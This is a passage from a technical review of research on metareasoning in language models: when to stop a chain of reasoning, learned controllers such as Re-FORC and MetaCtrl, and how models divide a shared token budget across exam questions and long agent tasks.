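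The formula assumes that the agent can keep the better of its old and new answers, as someone opening boxes can keep the best prize. But a model working on a maths problem often can't tell which of two answers is better. If its current answer has a 60% chance of being right, and that chance is forecast to stay at 60% however long the model continues, more reasoning is not expected to help. The formula still gives an expected gain of $0.6 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.24$, before subtracting the penalty for more reasoning, because it treats the later answer as an independent attempt.

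Zabounidis and colleagues tested Re-FORC on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using MATH-500 and three recent school mathematics contests. For the 4B model, at the same accuracy, it used 26% less computation on average than cutting every chain at a fixed length. It used 21% less than DeepConf, which stops when the model's confidence in its recent tokens drops. For each model, its largest gain in accuracy over the fixed cut-off at equal computation was about four points.

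A user can change the penalty per token without retraining, because it affects only the index, not the forecast. The forecasts are weakest early in a chain, when a good decision to stop would save the most computation. Zabounidis and colleagues also report that the add-on is sometimes overconfident, so the program continues chains it should abandon.

### How much reasoning is wasted?

All these methods assume that models often reason for too long. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* by finding the step where the right answer first appears in a chain of reasoning. In one example, a model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more. Across three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, more than half of the correct chains for MATH-500 continued after the right answer had appeared. The stronger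 models did not do substantially better than the weakest.

This measure overstates the waste because it uses knowledge that the model doesn't have when an answer first appears. The VOC of a check depends on what it might reveal, as judged before it runs, so a check that could have found a mistake may have been worth running even if it confirmed the answer.

Huang and colleagues then searched for better chains by extending several at once and keeping those to which the model gives the highest average probability per token. On 100 problems from MATH-500, with a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut the average length of the reasoning from 3,126 to 2,213 tokens. As the search widened, the token that closes the reasoning came to rank first among the candidate tokens when it appeared. Huang and colleagues conclude that models contain implicit information about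 when to stop, which ordinary sampling hides.

The search changes which chain the model writes, so the experiment shows only that good short chains exist and that the model's own probabilities help to find them. It doesn't show that a model partway through an ordinary chain can predict whether the next step will be worthwhile.

The chains are still useful for training. Huang and colleagues used a similar search to find chains for reinforcement learning, and added two of them to every group of eight. The 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 91.6% to 93.0%, and its responses shrank from 3,871 to 2,141 tokens. The same training with ordinary chains gave 92.0% and 3,219 tokens. On a set of olympiad problems, the method halved the length of the 8B model's responses but lowered its accuracy from 46.6% to 45.4%.

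Continuing to reason can also make the answer worse, since a model may abandon a right answer for a wrong one. At each point in a chain of reasoning, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish the chance that the model would be right if it stopped now from the chance that its final answer will be right. The second doesn't drift in any predictable direction, just as simulating B leaves the estimate of B unchanged on average. If the first is 80% and the second is 75%, stopping now gains five percentage points of accuracy over running to the end.

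In 379 cases where a 1.5B model had a right answer, continuing to reason lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss. Even a stopping rule with perfect knowledge would raise accuracy by at most 1.8 points with the 1.5B model and 2.5 with a 7B model. The main reason to stop early is therefore to save tokens.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why longer chains look worse than they are. A model finishes easy problems early, so the chains still running after 10,000 tokens are mostly attempts at hard ones. Their accuracy is low even if continuing made no chain worse. This effect explained the accuracy curves that fell with length in six models from three families, where the answers of chains still running stayed the same or improved. Comparing short and long answers to the same problem can mislead in a similar way, because going wrong may make a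 chain longer.

### Steering a chain as well as stopping it

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, give the controller more choices. It is a separate language model with 4 billion parameters that reads the reasoning of another model, which stays unchanged. At the end of a paragraph it picks one of four actions:

- *Continue* leaves the chain alone.
- *Fast think* adds a short instruction to be more concise.
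- *Skip think* adds an instruction to go straight to the solution with only the necessary steps.
- *Stop think* tells the model to conclude and answer.

Wen and colleagues train the controller by reinforcement learning from the final result. A wrong answer scores −1 however long the chain is, so the controller never gains by stopping early with a wrong answer. A right answer scores 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 if its chain is shorter than those of other right answers to the same problem. If three right chains have 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, their scores are 1.5, 1.25 and 1. When they doubled the bonus, the chains became shorter still, but accuracy fell below that of the uncontrolled model on four of five benchmarks.

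They trained the controller with DeepSeek's 7B model. Its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 53.3% to 59.0%, with 47% fewer tokens. The controller also worked with larger models without further training. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1% and output length fell by 54%. With a 32B model, accuracy was almost unchanged (62.3% and 62.1%) and output length fell by 46%. Some of the gains were measured on few problems. AIME 2024 has only 30, so the controller's improvement there from 50.0% to 56.7% means two more right answers.

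The gain with the 7B model is larger than the 2.5 points that perfect stopping could add in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different sets of benchmarks and the controller's instructions also change what the model writes.

Training made the controller intervene less. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it chose *continue* 0.6% of the time before training and 77% afterwards. The trained controller also adjusted to difficulty, choosing *stop think* 15% of the time on the easiest problems and 5% on the hardest.

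Wen and colleagues also used more powerful general-purpose models to control the same 7B model, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. The table shows the 7B model's accuracy under each controller.

| Controller | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| MetaCtrl | 88.0 | 56.7 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.6 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
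| GLM-5.2 | 82.0 | 36.7 | 40.4 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 78.2 | 30.0 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.4 | 30.0 | 38.9 |

On the mathematics problems, the larger models did more harm than good. Three of them often told the 7B model to hurry or skip steps on difficult problems. This is weak evidence about how well they manage their own reasoning, because they had no training for the task and had to judge how much reasoning a much weaker model needed. A strong model could easily underestimate that.

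### How much look-ahead these systems have learned

OS-Pruner, Re-FORC and MetaCtrl go beyond the one-step estimate in that they learn from results that arrive long after the decision being trained. It is less clear whether the longer look-ahead improves their decisions, because the main comparisons are with threshold rules, fixed lengths and shorter styles of writing. A direct test would train two versions of the same stopping rule, one with the longer look-ahead and one using only the effect of the next paragraph. If the two did equally well, most of the benefit would come from comparing stopping with continuing, rather than from looking further ahead.

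The tests also cover an unusually easy case for look-ahead, because a recorded chain has only one future and a program can grade the answer at every point in it. An agent choosing among many lines of reasoning would have to try each one to collect the same evidence. In most of these systems, the controller can only stop a fixed reasoner or let it continue. It can learn that a certain kind of paragraph usually leads to an answer, but it can't replace a bad approach with a better one. MetaCtrl's four actions mostly change how briefly the model writes rather than which idea it tries next.

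*State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with only 582 parameters that chooses which earlier steps the model can see when it writes the next one, and when to stop. On Llama 8B, the controller beat the best rival method in each of four areas by 7 to 16 percentage points. It learned to stop from indirect signals of whether reasoning should continue, rather than from the value of continuing, so it is less informative about look-ahead.

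Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, partly because a program can check a numerical answer after every paragraph of reasoning. RaM also covers science, common sense and logic, and MetaCtrl also covers science and code, but neither checks answers partway through a chain of reasoning. Grading a half-finished essay, legal opinion or research plan would be much harder.

The models are also small by current standards. RaM, Re-FORC and the search by Huang and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, OS-Pruner's largest had 20 billion, and MetaCtrl's largest reported reasoner had 32 billion. MetaCtrl also used newer, more powerful models, but only as controllers of the 7B model. None of these experiments stops or steers a frontier model's own reasoning, and Ehab and colleagues say larger experiments are needed to find out whether their method would improve frontier models.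 OS-Pruner and Re-FORC read a model's internal activations, so outside researchers could not apply them to a model that a company offers only through an online service. MetaCtrl reads only the text of the chain, so it is easier to try on such a model, but only if the company shows the full chain and lets users interrupt it.

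## Do language models plan how to spend computation over a whole task?

A language model working on one problem mostly has to decide when to stop. If several problems share one token budget, it also has to decide which to work on, because each token it writes on one leaves fewer for the others.

Suppose an exam has four questions and the model can write 3,000 tokens in total. The first question takes 2,000 tokens and is worth 3 points. Each of the other three takes 1,000 tokens and is worth 5 points. A model that works through the exam in order finishes two questions and scores 8, while one that skips the first question finishes the other three and scores 15.

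Even when tokens are free, using them on one question gives up the points they could earn on another. Economists call the value of this lost opportunity a shadow price. In this exam it is 5 points per 1,000 tokens, so solving the first question gains 3 points but gives up 10. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea with CLEAR, a method that works from outside the model. CLEAR divides a fixed number of tokens among a batch of questions and gives none to questions that are not expected to benefit enough to justify them. It helped most when tokens were scarce. An agent working alone would have to divide its tokens itself.

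### Exams with one budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model saw every question and its point value at the start, and had one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could work in any order, skip questions and come back to them. After it finished reasoning, it stated its answers in a separate step that did not count towards the budget.

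Five of the models are open-weight, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The other two are DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which Fan and colleagues used through an online service. They built 50 exams of each length and reused the same questions with different orders and point values to isolate the effect of each change.

To measure effort, they cut each reasoning text at the labels "Q1", "Q2" and so on, and counted the tokens after each label. This is approximate because a model can mention one question while thinking about another. The table shows how closely effort followed three features of a question, averaged over the seven models. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that effort followed the feature perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated. The figures for position and difficulty each hold the other constant.

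| Questions in the exam | Effort and position | Effort and difficulty | Effort and point value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Later questions received fewer tokens, and the drop was larger in longer exams. The models also worked on the questions largely in the order listed, with a correlation of about 0.68 at every exam length. Harder questions received more tokens, but this effect shrank as the budget got tighter. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty instead of planning for it, continuing once they reach a hard question but not setting tokens aside in advance.

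A question counted as seriously attempted if the model spent at least 200 tokens on it or worked on it in at least two separate stretches. The open-weight models attempted 80% of the questions in the shortest exams and 40% in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash attempted 4.5 questions on average in exams with ten questions and 4.7 in exams with twenty.

### Which questions received the tokens

Skipping questions is sensible if the model skips the right ones. To check this, Fan and colleagues had each model solve each question alone, with up to 40,960 tokens. They calculated a question's value per token by dividing its points by the tokens the model used, and set the value to zero if the answer was wrong. Choosing the best set of questions is a knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly when the numbers are large, but taking the questions with the highest value per token is a reasonable rule.

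The models did not prioritize the best-value questions. In ten-question exams with random point values, the questions they attempted overlapped 59% with an equal number of best-value questions, the same as random choice would give. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About 32% of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had answered wrongly when it had plenty of tokens.

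That last figure probably overstates the avoidable waste. A model can't know before it starts that it will fail, and one failed attempt doesn't prove that another would fail. The overlap with the earliest questions doesn't depend on that estimate, so it is stronger evidence that position drove the choice.

Fan and colleagues also compared the shared budget with an equal split, in which the model solves each question in a separate prompt with an equal share of the tokens. On average, the shared budget scored 2.6 percentage points higher with five questions, about the same with ten, and 5.0 points lower with twenty, where all seven models did worse than with the equal split. Poor allocation may not explain the whole loss, because the other nineteen questions in a shared prompt can also distract the model.

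Telling the models to plan their token use helped them reach more questions. In the longest exams, the open-weight models' coverage rose from 40% to 54%. But the order in which they solved questions barely changed, and the correlation between effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The models spread their tokens more evenly without directing them to the questions worth more points.

The clearest test put the hardest questions first and made them worth the least. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still mostly followed the order of the exam, and scored 16 and 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. The open-weight models mostly scored about the same in both orders, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, tended to work on later questions first. In a smaller set of tests on predicting the output of short programs, four of the models followed the listed order almost exactly, and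 the effort spent on a question was again almost unrelated to its point value.

### Short look-ahead, or no comparison at all?

This behaviour resembles the one-step control described in earlier sections. A controller that evaluates the next paragraph only by whether it will help with the current question doesn't account for how much those tokens could help with a later one. It will therefore use tokens freely at the start and run out before the end.

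But the one-step policy of Hay and colleagues would at least compare the questions. If one more paragraph were equally likely to solve a 15-point question or a 1-point question, the policy would choose the 15-point question. The models hardly responded to points, so in this respect they did less than a one-step policy would.

A true one-step policy could produce the same pattern if no single paragraph can solve any question from scratch. The first paragraph on every question then has a one-step value of zero, however many points the question is worth, just as opening the first of two doors did. All the questions are tied, and the policy could break the tie by following the order of the exam. Once the model is halfway through the first question, another paragraph there might finish it, while a paragraph on the second still can't, so the policy stays on the first.

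Other causes would produce the same behavior. The model may have learned from its training text that people answer numbered questions in order. It may also be unable to track how many tokens it has used or predict which questions it can solve. Fan and colleagues varied the instructions, the order and the points, but not the information the model had about its own token use. Giving the model a running token count and an estimate of the tokens needed for each question would help to separate the effects of a short look-ahead from those of missing information.

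*AllocBench* (2026) found that frontier models from several families could divide a budget in the abstract but failed to do so when deciding which reusable scripts to write for a series of tasks. Writing a script uses resources immediately, and almost all of its benefit comes from saving resources on similar tasks later. *TRIAGE* (2026) tests planning separately from doing the tasks, by scoring a plan that the model must commit to before it attempts any of them.

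### Training a model to skip questions

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (*ROI-Reasoning*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to decide before each problem whether it is worth attempting. The model sees three mathematics problems at once and has 1,024 tokens for all of them. It must answer in the given order and cannot go back.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving the first problem, which would use 900 tokens, and an 80% chance of solving each of the other two, which need 400 tokens each. If it attempts the first problem, it has 124 tokens left, too few for either of the others, and expects 0.05 correct answers. If it skips the first, it expects 1.6. A controller that considered only the first problem would attempt it, because a 5% chance is better than none.

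The training has two stages:

1. In the first stage, the model learns to write a cost prediction before each solution. There are three levels, for fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, and more than 512. Zhao and colleagues collect the model's own correct solutions, label each with the number of tokens it really took, and train the model on them. If the model fails a problem in every one of several attempts, the label becomes "skip".
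2. In the second stage, the model takes whole exams, and the program cuts it off when the budget runs out. A problem earns 1 if the answer is right and the predicted cost level was also right, and otherwise 0. The program compares 12 attempts at the same exam and makes the choices in the better ones more likely.

Skipping a problem earns no points by itself, so it can raise the score only through later problems. The program gives every token in an attempt the same credit, based on the score for the whole exam. The one-step estimate, by contrast, would give a skip no value.

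The table shows the average number of right answers out of three when the harder problems tend to come early. Zhao and colleagues trained with 1,024 tokens, so the 512-token budget was new to the model.

| Training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuning on right answers, no cost predictions | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning for right answers | 1.19 | 0.68 |
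| Fine-tuning with cost predictions | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Full method | 1.12 | 0.93 |

Zhao and colleagues report an improvement of up to 417%, from 0.18 for the best method without training to 0.93 for theirs on the same model. The gap is much smaller in the fairer comparison with other trained versions. Fine-tuning on right answers, without any cost predictions, raised the score from 0.15 to 0.76, so most of the improvement may come from practice at solving short problems briefly. At 1,024 tokens, the version without cost predictions scored slightly higher than the full method. The predictions did help when the budget shrank to a size the model had not seen in training.

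Reinforcement learning over whole exams added 0.12 to 0.17 right answers to fine-tuning with predictions of token use. When Zhao and colleagues instead used an outside program that allocated tokens greedily, the score was barely higher than with fine-tuning alone. This is some evidence that learning from the whole exam helps, although the reinforcement learning may also have made the model better at mathematics. The advantage held in exams of four and five problems, and similar training worked on multiple-choice questions and code.

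The trained model's score also dropped less when the exam no longer ran from easy to hard. At 512 tokens, it fell by 14%, compared with 73% for the untrained model.

The order of the problems is fixed, so the method cannot teach a model to start with the best one, which Fan and colleagues' models also failed to do. A skip is final, so the model can't try a problem for 50 tokens and then decide whether to skip it. In the main tests every right answer earns one point, so they measure whether the model saves tokens for later problems but not whether it favours the more valuable ones.

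### A separate controller for a long task

An agent that spends hours on a proof or a program has to decide what to work on as it goes, whereas an exam comes with a list of questions. At any moment the agent might fix a weak step, check a result or start again. Many agents make this choice in a single model call that also processes the entire history of the run. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, instead used a separate process to make the choice.

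Their agent has workers that do the task and a controller that decides what the workers should do but never works on the task itself. Each worker is either a single model call that writes a solution or a coding agent that can run commands. A memory stores every worker's output under a label, and the controller keeps a short written summary of the run that it rewrites in each cycle.

One cycle has four stages:

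1. **Assess.** The controller reads the new outputs and updates its summary. On the reasoning tasks it also judges whether each solution is probably correct, has gaps or is fundamentally wrong.
2. **Propose.** It lists possible next steps. This stage does not see the remaining budget, so expensive ideas can still reach the list.
3. **Evaluate.** It weighs the likely gain from each step against its cost and the remaining budget, rates each as high, medium or low value, and recommends what to run.
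4. **Dispatch.** It writes the workers' instructions and chooses which earlier outputs each worker will see. If the decision was to stop, it submits one of the stored outputs.

Suppose the main argument of a proof looks sound but uses an unproven lemma. The first stage records the lemma as the weak point. The second might list proving the lemma, having another worker check the main argument, and trying a different approach. The third might choose the lemma because the whole proof depends on it, and the fourth sends a worker the proof so far with instructions to settle that step. If the lemma turns out to be false, the next cycle can abandon the approach.

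The third stage uses a verbal prompt to have the controller estimate the value of computation. The controller does not calculate the probabilities of possible results that the metalevel Markov decision process requires, and it was not trained to make these estimates. Dahal and colleagues describe the stage as a qualitative judgement, not an exact optimisation or a learned estimator.

The prompt's wording does leave room for more look-ahead than the one-step estimate has. For the reasoning tasks, the controller is prompted to rate how much closer a step would bring the run to a correct answer, so checking a lemma can get a high rating even if it leaves the proof unfinished. Dahal and colleagues tested how well the controller judges finished solutions, but not how well it rates possible next steps.

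The controller always runs all four stages and never decides whether a whole cycle of deliberation is worth running. This fixed routine avoids the infinite regress of deciding how to decide.

### What the separate controller gained

For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a direct-control agent with the same workers and the same ways of instructing them. It chooses each action in one model call that includes the full history. Both agents used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, without extra training.

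They ran four benchmarks. IMO ProofBench-Advanced has 30 olympiad-style proofs, ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, and LongCoT-mini has 507 problems that take many dependent steps. In ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild each of 200 programs from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The agents had 100 model calls per problem on the first three benchmarks and 1,200 on ProgramBench, including the controller's own calls. Each cell gives the score with direct control, then with the four-stage controller.

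| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 pairings, but some of the differences are tiny. With it, Opus 4.8 solved three more of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-5.5 solved about two more of the 507 LongCoT-mini problems. Dahal and colleagues say that their figures do not establish statistical significance for every difference. The consistent direction is better evidence than any single pairing. If the two agents were equally good and the pairings independent, the controller would score higher in all 12 only once in 4,096 times. The real probability is higher because the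 three models attempted the same problems, so the pairings are not independent.

On ProgramBench the four-stage agent also beat two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (58.0% with GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (65.5% with Opus 4.8). Dahal and colleagues switched off or restricted both products' built-in tools and sent all their actions through a single command-line tool, so both might score higher in their normal setup.

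Part of the gain came from finding more correct answers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proofs, the share of runs in which some worker produced a correct proof rose by 20 percentage points. The controller was also better than the workers at judging proofs. When it compared a correct proof with an incorrect one, it ranked the correct one higher 88% of the time. Ranking by the workers' own confidence was right 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The advantage was smaller with the other two models.

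An agent can find a right answer and still submit a wrong one. On ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.5, the four-stage agent's final choice beat a random pick from its last candidates by 11 points, compared with 3 points for direct control. On LongCoT-mini with Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, direct control chose slightly better. The four-stage agent also did worse than direct control on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini. A preliminary look at those runs suggests that extra checking led it to abandon right answers.

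### The cost of explicit control

Each cycle of the four-stage agent uses at least four model calls before any worker starts, while direct control uses one. With 25 calls and one single-call worker per cycle, the four-stage agent would run at most five workers and direct control would run twelve. The overhead matters less if the controller starts many workers at once, or if each worker makes many calls, as on ProgramBench.

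Even there, explicit control did not help at 400 calls. With Opus 4.8, the four-stage agent scored 56.6% and direct control scored 62.7%. With GPT-5.5, the four-stage agent was also slightly behind, but its score rose from 64.1% to 71.5% as the limit grew to 1,200 calls, while direct control stayed near 64%.

Direct control with GPT-5.5 used only about 18% of its 1,200 calls, or roughly 216. The four-stage agent used 89% to 101% of its calls across the three models. It can slightly exceed the limit because workers that have already started are allowed to finish. Its 7.8-point gain with GPT-5.5 therefore took about five times as many calls. If users paid for each call, some would prefer direct control.

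The agents' instructions also differed on when to stop. On ProgramBench, the four-stage agent is told to continue as long as the answer to "would one more worker dispatch add more than nothing?" is yes, so any gain, however small, justifies another call until the budget runs out. The direct-control agent is told only to finish when the program is ready. This difference may explain some of the gap in persistence, and adding the four-stage agent's instruction to the direct-control prompt would be a simple test.

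Persistence alone doesn't fully explain the results. With Opus 4.8, direct control roughly doubled its calls as its allowance grew, from 376 to 768, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. The four-stage agent gained 10.6 points over the same range of allowances, though it started from a lower score.

Agents that make the same number of calls may also use different amounts of computation, because one call may read and write far more tokens than another. Direct control's history passed a million characters in the longest proof runs with Opus 4.8, while the four-stage controller's summary stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands. Comparing agents by number of calls could therefore favour either one, depending on how much the controller reads back from memory and how much the workers write. Dahal and colleagues draw no conclusions about tokens or running time.

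Which method performs better can depend on the unit used to measure computation. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) cites evidence that on questions needing several linked facts, one long chain of reasoning often matches or beats a group of cooperating agents when both have the same number of thinking tokens. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) treats model turns, tool calls and tokens as separate kinds of budget and trains agents under each.

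A controller also needs to predict how many tokens a step will use, which is hard because an agent's later calls take the output of earlier ones as input. *TokenCast* (2026) learns to forecast this from recorded runs. In replays of old runs, controlling the budget with these forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while finishing the same share of runs. The paper leaves steering a live agent with the forecasts to future work.

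Dahal and colleagues changed three things at once: the four stages, the short summary in place of the full history, and the controller's access to memory. They say their experiment shows the value of the whole design, not of any one part. The short summary alone might explain much of the gain, since models have trouble finding relevant information in very long texts. Separating the effects would require tests that remove one part at a time. The paper is dated 30 September 2026, and no independent team appears to have replicated it.

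### A controller with its parts tested separately

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CoT²-Meta*, ran tests of that kind on a smaller problem. Their controller manages the reasoning on one question as a growing tree of partial solutions. It can extend, drop or repair a branch, stop and answer, or decline to answer. They designed its rules by hand rather than training them. A model scores the quality of each branch's reasoning, and the controller combines this score with its confidence in the branch's answer.

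With a maximum budget of 16 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 as the underlying model, the method averaged 79.3% over 15 benchmarks, about three points more than the best rival search method. On MATH, a set of competition problems, removing the rule that drops weak branches lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 88.2% and raised average token use from 5,280 to 9,850. Repairing every branch instead of selected ones lowered accuracy to 88.5% and used 8,920 tokens. These tests suggest that choosing where to work helped, apart from the amount of work done. The figures need some caution because the method scored only 85.3% in a separate test on MATH with a budget of 64, which is hard to reconcile with 92.8% at 16.

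The controller looks only a short way ahead. It ranks branches by how good they look now, plus a bonus for those it has visited less often, and it does not estimate what more work on a branch would add. The bonus is a version of the bandit rule that Hay and colleagues rejected for choosing simulations.
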